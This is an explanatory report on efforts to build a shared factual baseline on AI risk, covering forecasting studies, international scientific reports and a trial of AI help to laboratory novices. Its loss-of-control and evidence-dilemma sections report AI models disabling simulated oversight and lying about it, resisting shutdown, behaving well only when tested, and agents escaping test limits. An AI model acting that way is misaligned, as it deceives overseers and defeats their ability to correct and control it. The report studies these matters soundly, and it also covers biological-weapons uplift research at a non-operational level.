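In April 2025 two widely read essays gave opposite accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes AI taking over AI research and quickly becoming superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did.

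That July, CSET held a workshop at which Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which the teams behind the two essays rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it later in 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

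The statement depends on a definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and more cheaply. All the authors agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within ten years. Some disputes that had seemed to be about forecasts were therefore partly about definitions, and the joint text removed them.

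The failed search matters because if both sides predict the same events for the next few years, nothing they observe in those years can be expected to bring them together. They did still differ about when strong AGI would arrive. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, while Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it soon and accepted that its arrival within a decade would mean their view had failed. This is a real crux, but it is also a clear case of the evidence dilemma, because it can be resolved in the worried side's favour only once the thing they are worried about already exists.

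### Checking the shared forecasts

The authors all expected that in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025 and that AI systems would "not be able to independently discover new science", but the second prediction has already proved wrong.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In October OpenAI published solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. Its model had worked on about 4,000, mostly from a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026).

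A model found a new proof from one prompt more than two years before the date in the forecast. That is independent discovery in the ordinary sense, even though a defender of the forecast could say that people still chose the problems and that mathematics needs no laboratory.

Another shared forecast is harder to check. The authors said they would not be very surprised if, even at the end of 2029, AI still failed at simple jobs such as booking a flight, because a system can do well on average and still make rare mistakes that no travel agent would make. They did not predict that AI would fail, so neither outcome would prove them wrong.

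Agreement between opponents is usually better evidence than agreement between allies, because opponents are less likely to share a bias. But these opponents were looking at the same AI systems in the same year, and could be surprised by the same thing. In the months before the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had also moved their median dates for strong AGI two to four years later. That brought them closer to Kapoor and Narayanan shortly before AI progress in mathematics surprised both sides. The later dates may still prove more accurate, since strong AGI has not arrived, but the convergence was not itself a sign of accuracy.

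The 2023 study also asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, such as the Collatz conjecture. The median sceptic thought this more likely than the median concerned participant did, at 20 per cent against 10. Participants' forecasts implied that the answer would hardly change either side's view of the risk of catastrophe. The median concerned participant would have put that risk at 20 per cent after a "yes" and about 24 per cent after a "no", while the median sceptic would have stayed close to 0.1 per cent either way. These were ten-minute forecasts, and people might react differently to the real event.

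### The expert panel in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a round of questions that the panel answered in May and June.

One question was whether AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the median member of the public at 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from AI errors in critical infrastructure. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this milder harm, although in 2022 they had been much less worried about catastrophe. Similarly, the groups in the 2023 study gave close forecasts for many bad outcomes but differed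 by a factor of several hundred on whether an AI would deliberately kill everyone.

The panel also considered an AI-related catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It gave separate forecasts for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

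| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

So the median expert thinks a catastrophe this century is five times as likely if progress is rapid. The forecasts do not show that speed alone causes the difference, because a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways. But optimists and pessimists on the panel both expected speed to add to the danger because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. Participants in 2023 had been divided on much the same point.

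This makes the pace of progress a promising crux, and it will be largely settled by 2030. Settling it would narrow the gap between two people only if they now expect different speeds. For those who expect the same speed, governments' record of responding to smaller AI accidents may be a better crux.

Whether the panel's forecast about government action came true depends on how the question is worded. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Institute did not count this because the models had already been released. It read its own question correctly, but many people would say that the government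 had just done what the forecasters had in mind.

### Acceptance and use

The joint statement comes closest to a shared factual baseline, because the rival authors wrote it together and each accepted every line. This is stronger acceptance than most of the earlier attempts achieved, though it binds only the few people who signed it. In the 2023 study, participants could comment on the researchers' account of their disagreement and suggest corrections. Agreement on a description of the dispute is useful, but it does not narrow the dispute itself.

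The range of claims narrowed very little. Almost nobody changed their views in the tournament, and the concerned group shifted by five points in the 2023 study, at least partly because of the news. The workshop found that forecasts already overlapped. The description of the disagreement did improve. After 2023 it was harder to claim that sceptics had not heard the arguments, or that the two sides expected very different things from AI in the next few years.

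Unlike the liver transplant panel, whose answer Medicare was waiting for, these exercises had no decision-maker waiting for their results, and it is hard to point to a decision that any of them changed. They do suggest that some decisions need less agreement than the arguments about probability imply. In the joint statement, people who expected wildly different futures all supported independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, and a government able to track what AI companies are doing. One of the 2023 sceptics thought the policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, because both were "too damn high". That reasoning works for audits, which are cheap. A long halt to AI development would cost far more, and whether it is worthwhile could well depend on which number is right.

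## International scientific reports on AI, 2023 to 2026

The two largest attempts at a shared account of AI risk began at governments' request, unlike the forecasting experiments. In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI. Both borrow heavily from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but neither includes the IPCC step that binds governments to the text.

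### The climate panel as a model

Two UN agencies founded the IPCC in 1988. It does no research of its own. Volunteer scientists assess what others have published, and a full set of reports takes them five to seven years. Each report goes through roughly these steps:

1. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom the governments elect, chooses among them for expertise and regional balance.
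2. Outside experts comment on a first draft, then experts and governments comment on a second. The authors have to answer every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors dealt with more than 78,000.
3. Government delegates meet the authors and approve a short summary for policymakers line by line.

The authors also rate their confidence in each claim on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high", based on how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. Where they can estimate a probability, they use fixed terms, with "likely" meaning at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent.

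Line-by-line approval is slow, but it makes it hard for a government to disown a sentence its own delegates accepted. It also gives delegates a chance to remove what they dislike. In 2014, they cut figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary of a report on reducing emissions, but the data stayed in the full report.

Review does not catch every error. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements based on little evidence. *Climate Change Prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argues that the opposite fault is more common, and that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama".

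Readers also misunderstand the graded terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) found in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* that people took "very likely" to mean well under 90 per cent, even with the official scale in front of them. Printing the numbers beside the words helped, and any report could easily do this.

### The International AI Safety Report

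Yoshua Bengio has chaired the International AI Safety Report since it began. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed in autumn 2025 because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report to keep up. The second full edition came out in February 2026.

A team of more than 30 people drafted the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Outside specialists reviewed early drafts, and then senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an expert advisory panel reviewed the whole text. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated one member of the panel.

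These nominees have much less power than the delegates who approve an IPCC summary. They give technical feedback, and the writers decide what to do with it. Bengio has final responsibility for the text, which makes no policy recommendations. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any contributor or any government. This arrangement protects the writers from political editing and lets them finish in a year, but it also means a government can nominate an expert and praise the report without having accepted any of its text.

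People from opposing sides worked on the report. Sayash Kapoor, who expects AI to spread slowly like other technologies, was one of the writers, and his co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Eli Lifland, who helped write the much more alarming *AI 2027*, was an informal reviewer. Their involvement is a reason to expect the report to treat both sides fairly, but because of the disclaimer, it is only weak evidence that they agree with its contents.

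The 2026 edition drops the first edition's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly because the UN panel would cover a wider range of topics. People who think AI's present harms deserve more attention than its speculative ones therefore have less reason to read it.

### The United Nations panel

At a summit in Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that governments needed "facts we can trust—and share", Common Dreams reported. That month the General Assembly appointed the 40 scientists and other experts he had recommended for the UN's artificial intelligence panel. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection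 Unit Members* (2026). Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Two members are from the United States and two are from China.

Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. They had less than five months to produce the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), which came out on 1 July. The first full report is due in 2027. The panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula the IPCC has long used. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

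Governments do not approve this text either. The members call it a "broad consensus" and say that no member is expected to endorse every point. That is a reasonable way for 40 people to finish a report in a few months, but readers cannot tell which points some members rejected, or how many rejected each one.

The two reports are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the safety report. The panel also cites that report repeatedly, including on the evidence dilemma.

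### Loss of control in the two reports

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The two reports sort the claims about it quite differently:

| | Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | United Nations panel, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as established | Current systems lack the abilities needed, but show early forms of them in laboratories | Reliable ways of keeping control over highly autonomous systems are lacking; some models have broken safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down |
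| Stated as uncertain | When the abilities might become dangerous, and whether laboratory behaviour will carry over to real use | Whether AI that helps to build AI will speed up progress, as "some forecasters expect" |
| Stated as disputed among experts | How likely loss of control is, and whether it could lead to extinction | Nothing |

The statements in the first row do not contradict each other, because one is mainly about what AI systems can do and the other is about how good the safeguards are. But someone who read only the first statement would probably worry less than someone who read only the second.

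Bengio and colleagues explain the disagreement more clearly. They write that loss of control would require AI systems that have the necessary abilities, tend to use them harmfully, and are deployed where they can do damage. Some experts find the scenario implausible because they doubt that AI will ever have the abilities, others because they trust monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Readers can therefore see what evidence might change each expert's mind.

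The reports also give evidence on both sides of disputes over AI risk. When researchers in one experiment told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, which an AI would probably have to do to copy itself.

Even so, the wording does not show how divided the experts are. "Some experts" think extinction is plausible and "others" do not, but that would be true whether the split were fifty-fifty or ninety-nine to one. The report uses the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts of AI capabilities. It could also have used the Institute's surveys here, which show how widely estimates of the risk of catastrophe vary.

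The United Nations panel conceals more of the disagreement among experts. It writes that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as AI systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage this. It mentions no expert who disagrees, although its mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. It also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and biological misuse, but loss of control is not on the list.

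The panel does report disputes on other topics. It notes that economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten and says what economists disagree about. It also notes that experts contest some of the examples of deepfakes in elections. It may have omitted the dispute over loss of control out of haste, and the full report could correct this, but for now a sceptic has good reason to say that the panel left out the other side.

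In its summary, the panel says that the models resisted shutdown "in laboratory settings". Another passage, which calls deception "increasingly observed in practice", describes models "lying and cheating to avoid being shut down" without mentioning the laboratory. A newspaper that quoted only the second passage would mislead its readers.

Statements about "current" systems also go out of date quickly, so a sentence that was accurate in February could mislead someone who quoted it in August. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person half an hour but failed on longer ones. By July 2026, the UN panel was reporting that the length of the tasks agents could finish had been doubling every four to seven months, and that if this continued, agents would soon manage work that takes programmers days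 or weeks. Later that month, OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test.

### The evidence dilemma

Both reports describe the evidence dilemma, in which policymakers must either act on thin evidence or wait for proof that may arrive too late. AI changes within months, while studies of its effects can take years. Developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and they keep much of what they know private. Models have also become better at recognising tests and may behave well only because they are being tested, so more testing will not necessarily show whether they are safe.

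The main objection to waiting is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Waiting also has consequences, because companies keep deploying AI in the meantime, and removing a system from a power grid or a bank is harder than keeping it out.

Those who object to acting early also have a strong case. Rules based on a wrong guess may deprive people of useful technology without reducing the danger, and they are seldom easy to repeal. Governments may not notice that the rules have failed. The United Nations panel counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and found that people rarely measure whether they work. And if the mere possibility of catastrophe justified a rule, it could also justify almost any restriction on any new technology.

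Bengio and colleagues present the dilemma by giving equal weight to the dangers of acting too early and of waiting, while the UN panel's summary mentions only that the evidence may come too late. At the launch, Guterres went further and urged leaders to act "without delay" (United Nations, 2026). That is a legitimate political opinion, but it does not follow from the dilemma, which is equally a reason to worry about acting on bad evidence.

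Some measures largely avoid the problem. Requiring companies to report serious incidents or let outsiders test their models costs little and produces the missing evidence, so it is worth doing even if the risk turns out to be small. Governments and companies can also make "if–then" commitments, agreeing beforehand that a certain test result will trigger a certain restriction. The British trials of modified crops led to a decision partly because the parties had settled in advance what would count as harm.

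If–then commitments are harder to apply to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers cannot yet say how capable or badly behaved a model must be to warrant mandatory safeguards. A model that recognises it is being tested might also adjust its behaviour to stay below whatever limit they chose.

### Stating the evidence for and against separately

Recording uncertainty better is one way to act more sensibly under it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes that experts divide their judgement into three parts that add up to 100 per cent: how far the evidence supports a catastrophe, how far it counts against one, and how much they do not know. Lohn calls the first part "Belief" and the sum of the first and third "Plausibility". To get an ordinary probability, he divides the first part by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

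Lohn shows what this could mean for the sceptics and concerned participants of the 2023 study. The numbers below are invented, but they produce the median forecasts that the two groups began with:

| | Sceptic | Concerned person |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for catastrophe (Belief) | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Evidence against | 49.95% | 0.15% |
| Ignorance | 50% | 99.8% |
| Plausibility | 50.05% | 99.85% |
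| Resulting probability | 0.1% | 25% |

For the concerned person, the probability is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.15), or 25 per cent. For the sceptic, it is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 49.95), or 0.1 per cent. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because, although both people see the same evidence for a catastrophe, they disagree about how strong the reassuring evidence is. If real experts were like this, another alarming laboratory demonstration would do little to reduce their disagreement, and they should study whether safeguards work.

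Nobody asked the participants for these three numbers, and Lohn thinks their arguments also point to different levels of Belief. The example also shows a weakness in the arithmetic, since the concerned person's 25 per cent rests on only 0.2 per cent of what they would need to know. This person might reasonably decline to give a probability at all.

Combining several experts' answers is harder. Suppose two experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If they are undecided about the remaining 85 and 80 per cent, one standard rule gives a combined Belief of 32 per cent, because two sources support the claim and none opposes it. If they instead count the remainder as evidence against a catastrophe, the same rule gives 3 per cent. Lohn admits that the rules can produce strange results, that experts have had more practice with probabilities, and that nobody can check which method is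 more accurate about catastrophes that have not happened.

The three-part record therefore seems more useful for describing a disagreement than for calculation, but it would still improve on current practice. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that research on catastrophic AI risk mostly expresses uncertainty through narrative and alternative scenarios. Nuclear engineers can break an accident down into known failures and estimate each one, but nobody has such a list for an AI that can attempt almost any task. Until someone does, the two reports could at least list the evidence for, the evidence against and the unknowns under each risk, and date every entry.

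### Does announcing agreement change people's minds?

Research on climate change gives some idea of how the public would respond if a report could include the number of experts who agree with a finding. For *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2015) told Americans that 97 per cent of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change. People's estimates of the scientists' agreement rose by about 13 percentage points, but their own beliefs changed much less.

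Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) tested a similar message on more than 10,000 people in *A 27-Country Test of Communicating the Scientific Consensus on Climate Change*. The message clearly corrected people's idea of what scientists think and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but it had no direct effect on their support for public action. This is fairly strong evidence that such messages inform people without doing much to change what they want governments to do.

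People's values also affect whom they regard as an expert. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (*Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, 2011) showed Americans a fictional scientist with excellent qualifications and varied only the scientist's position on a disputed risk, such as climate change or nuclear waste. People were much more likely to call the scientist a trustworthy expert when the position suited their own cultural outlook. Two people who both respect science can therefore disagree about what most experts think, because each leaves out the experts on the other side.

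This is likely to be a problem for AI as well. People can discount experts who work for technology companies they distrust or for AI safety groups they think exaggerate. There is also no expert consensus on loss of control comparable to the 97 per cent agreement among climate scientists that humans are causing global warming. A report that implied one would be wrong, and readers who later heard from prominent dissenters might trust the rest of it less.

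### Reception in Washington, Beijing and elsewhere

The United States backed the first edition of the safety report but declined to back the second. It opposed the UN panel more openly, and before the February vote its representative called it a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

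The United States objected to the UN's right to produce findings, which is a question of legitimacy. The panel had not yet produced any findings to dispute. The US government seems to want information about the risks, but not from the UN. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June the government set up a voluntary arrangement for seeing the most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

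Some of the panel's statements have given its opponents grounds for criticism. It starts from the premise that the UN is the "foremost global forum" on risks of this kind, and it calls a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. The US government disputes both claims, and neither is a scientific finding. At the launch, Ressa said that the risks, including those "to our species", were "too high", which is a value judgement as well as a forecast. The co-chairs took a more defensible position in Geneva a few days later, when they declined to recommend policies because doing so would politicise the evidence.

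China nominated an expert for the safety report and voted for the UN panel. Its representative asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) as a "core issue". China is also setting up its own organisation, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in July. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) praised the panel's preliminary report for offering a factual baseline that all countries can refer to. Praise from a Chinese university doesn't show that the Chinese government accepts what the panel wrote about losing control of AI.

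Other governments supported the panel with conditions. Ukraine abstained because it suspected the Russian member of a conflict of interest. Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish their rules. This was good advice, and the panel would have improved its passages on loss of control by reporting such disagreements there.

### What has changed so far

The rival governments have accepted parts of the process but not the findings. China and the European countries support both reports, the United States supports neither, and no government has approved the text of either. Among experts, the safety report has the better claim to acceptance because known opponents helped with it. But those opponents have not signed it, whereas the 2025 joint statement on AI's future carries its authors' signatures.

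There is a little evidence that disagreement has narrowed. Tanner and colleagues describe a July meeting where policy specialists saw growing agreement across international forums about AI's risks, partly because of these two reports. The agreement was about which risks to list, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and lost jobs, and people who agree on that can still differ enormously about how likely each risk is. Priorities also differed in the consultations before the Geneva meeting, where governments ranked capacity-building first and most other groups ranked safety first.

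It is hard to name a decision that either report changed. A House of Lords Library briefing from January 2026 distinguished active from passive loss of control, as the safety report does, so the reports probably shape how officials describe the problem. Some regulators also need estimates of risk. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods to estimate the large-scale risks those models create. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any. Neither international report estimates the probability of losing control of an AI system, so regulators cannot compare a company's estimate with one in the reports.

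## Measuring one disputed risk: AI help with biological weapons, 2023 to 2026

Much of the argument about AI and biological weapons depends on whether AI helps an untrained person do laboratory work. Researchers can test this by experiment, which they cannot yet do for the question of whether people will lose control of AI. They call such help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with AI than with other resources, such as an internet search. Between 2023 and 2026 the evidence progressed from classroom anecdotes to a randomised trial, but the trial's findings began to go out of date before it had finished.

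### The claims of 2023 and the first trials

In 2023 Soice and colleagues reported that chatbots could point users towards dangerous pathogens and ways around safety checks. People alarmed by this expected AI to spread abilities that only specialists had possessed. Sceptics replied that the information was already on the internet, and that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down.

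Researchers can test both replies by comparing people who have AI with people who have only the internet. The first comparisons tested planning on paper. In 2024 Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, a research institute, studied 36 people with varying expertise and found little difference between plans made with and without AI. The participants used public chatbots, which sometimes refused to help. In a study of 100 people, OpenAI gave some of them a less restricted version of GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, AI raised the accuracy of trained biologists' answers by 0.88 points and students' by 0.25, but either difference could have been due to chance.

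These results counted against the strongest claims about the chatbots of the time, but a written plan cannot show whether its author could carry it out. Hands-on studies were rare and had ten participants at most, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

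### A consensus report on a neighbouring question

A presidential order of October 2023 called for a study of AI and biosecurity. The Department of Defense commissioned the study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Twelve experts from universities, companies and government laboratories wrote the resulting report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). Nine outsiders reviewed a draft but were not asked to endorse its conclusions.

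The committee asked how much AI tools trained on biological data add to the danger of an engineered epidemic. It found that the tools could design toxins, which would probably threaten only a local area. They were of limited use for making existing pathogens more harmful, and no tool available at the time could design a virus from scratch. Anyone with a design would still have to produce it physically, and AI did not necessarily make that easier.

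The committee excluded general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which the argument about novices was mostly about. It also saw no classified material, and the National Academies state that the report is not a threat assessment. The experts had therefore agreed on a related question, and a sceptic who cited them as proof that chatbots do not help novices would be misreading them.

The National Academies' most useful recommendation was an "if-then" strategy, in which the government decides in advance which new datasets or AI abilities should trigger a fresh look at the risk. Datasets matter because AI tools learn from them. The strategy gives readers a way to tell when the report's findings no longer hold.

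### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran an experiment on the question about novices between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks' experience with the relevant laboratory work. All had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI companies' usual filters against dangerous biology questions were off.

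For eight weeks the participants worked alone, four hours a day, on five tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus, using low-risk materials. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them how to use it. The scientists who judged their results did not know who had used AI. Before the trial began, the team registered its main measure, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task:

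| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| First core task | 55% | 69% |
| Second core task | 18% | 16% |
| Third core task | 12% | 18% |
| Follow-up | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The bottom row represents five people without AI and four with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in the secondary results, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was on the first core task, though it was statistically significant only when the researchers excluded people who had missed too many sessions.

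Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered measure.

As the weeks passed, participants who had AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

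AI helped novices much more when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On three of four tests, novices with AI also beat experts without it. The AI systems often did better alone than with a novice using them.

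### What the trial was too small to detect

A null result can mean that AI gave no help, or that the trial was too small to detect the help it gave. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. The tasks were much harder than expected, so there were very few successes to compare.

Hong and colleagues calculated how this affected the trial's ability to detect a benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the success rate would have risen from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, and a trial of this size would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the increase. If AI had tripled the odds, the rate would have risen to about 17 per cent, and the chance of detection would have been 73 per cent.

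The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 AI did not transform what novices could do, but only weak evidence that it made no difference. A doubling would still worry a biosecurity official if enough people were trying.

### Forecasts made before the result

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI reached several stated abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test.

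That condition was realistic. One of the trial's co-authors wrote for METR (2026) that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had already outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties. But the experts were inferring danger from a written test, while the trial examined whether such knowledge helps a novice do laboratory work.

Before the trial's results came out, the Institute surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median respondent expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Superforecasters came closest, with 8 and 16 per cent, while virologists expected 30 and 40 per cent. The trial showed that most respondents had greatly overestimated how many novices would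 finish. It did not rule out the doubling they expected from AI, because a doubling of a much lower rate is within the trial's margin of error.

The survey also asked how different results would change people's estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. If a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median estimate would rise from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

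Conditional forecasts like these make it harder to dismiss a result by deciding afterwards that the test was never relevant. Someone who has already written that a strong result would double their estimate of the risk can't easily claim that a weak one means nothing. They also have less reason to adjust the standard to suit their side, because they write the forecast before they know which side the result will favour. The British crop trials had much the same advantage.

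Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the result. Twenty-six had lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 had not changed it and nine had raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent, and forecasts of what future trial results would imply covered a much narrower range than before. But the respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, which can make forecasts converge without any new evidence, so the trial may explain only part of the change.

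### How soon the finding expired

Four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended. Comparing the models in the trial with their successors shows how quickly AI models were changing.

One of the trial's models was Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said in its *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would give significant help to people trying to make such weapons, and it released the model with stronger safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, as able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons to someone with a basic technical background. By October it was treating even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small and fast model, the same way, according to Anthropic's model summaries (2026). It judged that neither model had reached its higher threshold,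 which concerns new weapons.

These ratings are precautions and do not measure what a novice can do. Anthropic calls them conservative and says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether any model passes the lower threshold. It had the same uncertainty about Opus 4, which was later among the models that gave novices no significant advantage on the trial's main measure. The ratings are a good reason to repeat the trial.

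A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, gives more direct evidence that the finding is out of date. It examined participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, and found that the 2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. On the second core task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 used both a combination of materials and a method that could have worked in their last attempt. Of these 29, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded. The others would probably have succeeded less often even with good advice, since the 29 may have been the more capable participants.

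The trial's measurement of how well novices do without AI should stay useful for longer, because their unaided performance will probably change more slowly than AI does. That performance had been a major point of disagreement. METR's author proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and the author thinks skilled staff are harder to find than the money.

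### What people still dispute

Some saw the null result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects us, and others as a sign that the 2025 models were not good enough. The reanalysis supports the second reading for at least one task. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) add in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that many people learn basic laboratory skills within weeks and only expert judgement takes years. Still, about 94 per cent of the participants failed to finish the core tasks in eight weeks. They had no teacher, but a novice working in secret might not have one either.

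It is also unclear how closely laboratory tasks resemble a real attack. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. But it also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for help, and stopped them after eight weeks. These restrictions made the work harder, and nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

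Trained scientists may be a greater concern than novices. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that the company did not say the scientists intended harm. A trial with trained scientists would be more relevant to such cases but harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

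Outsiders also depend on the companies for much of the evidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design. Developers' risk ratings are harder to check, because the developer sets the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides what the results mean. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess the model's ability to help with known weapons.

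### A baseline with a date on it

The rival camps have accepted the trial's result more fully than opponents accepted most earlier assessments. People who think the danger is growing used the trial's own records to argue that newer models would do better. They still disagree with the sceptics about what the result means for 2026, but that is a smaller dispute than whether AI could help novices at all. The range of forecasts also narrowed, and in this case researchers had recorded it before and after the trial.

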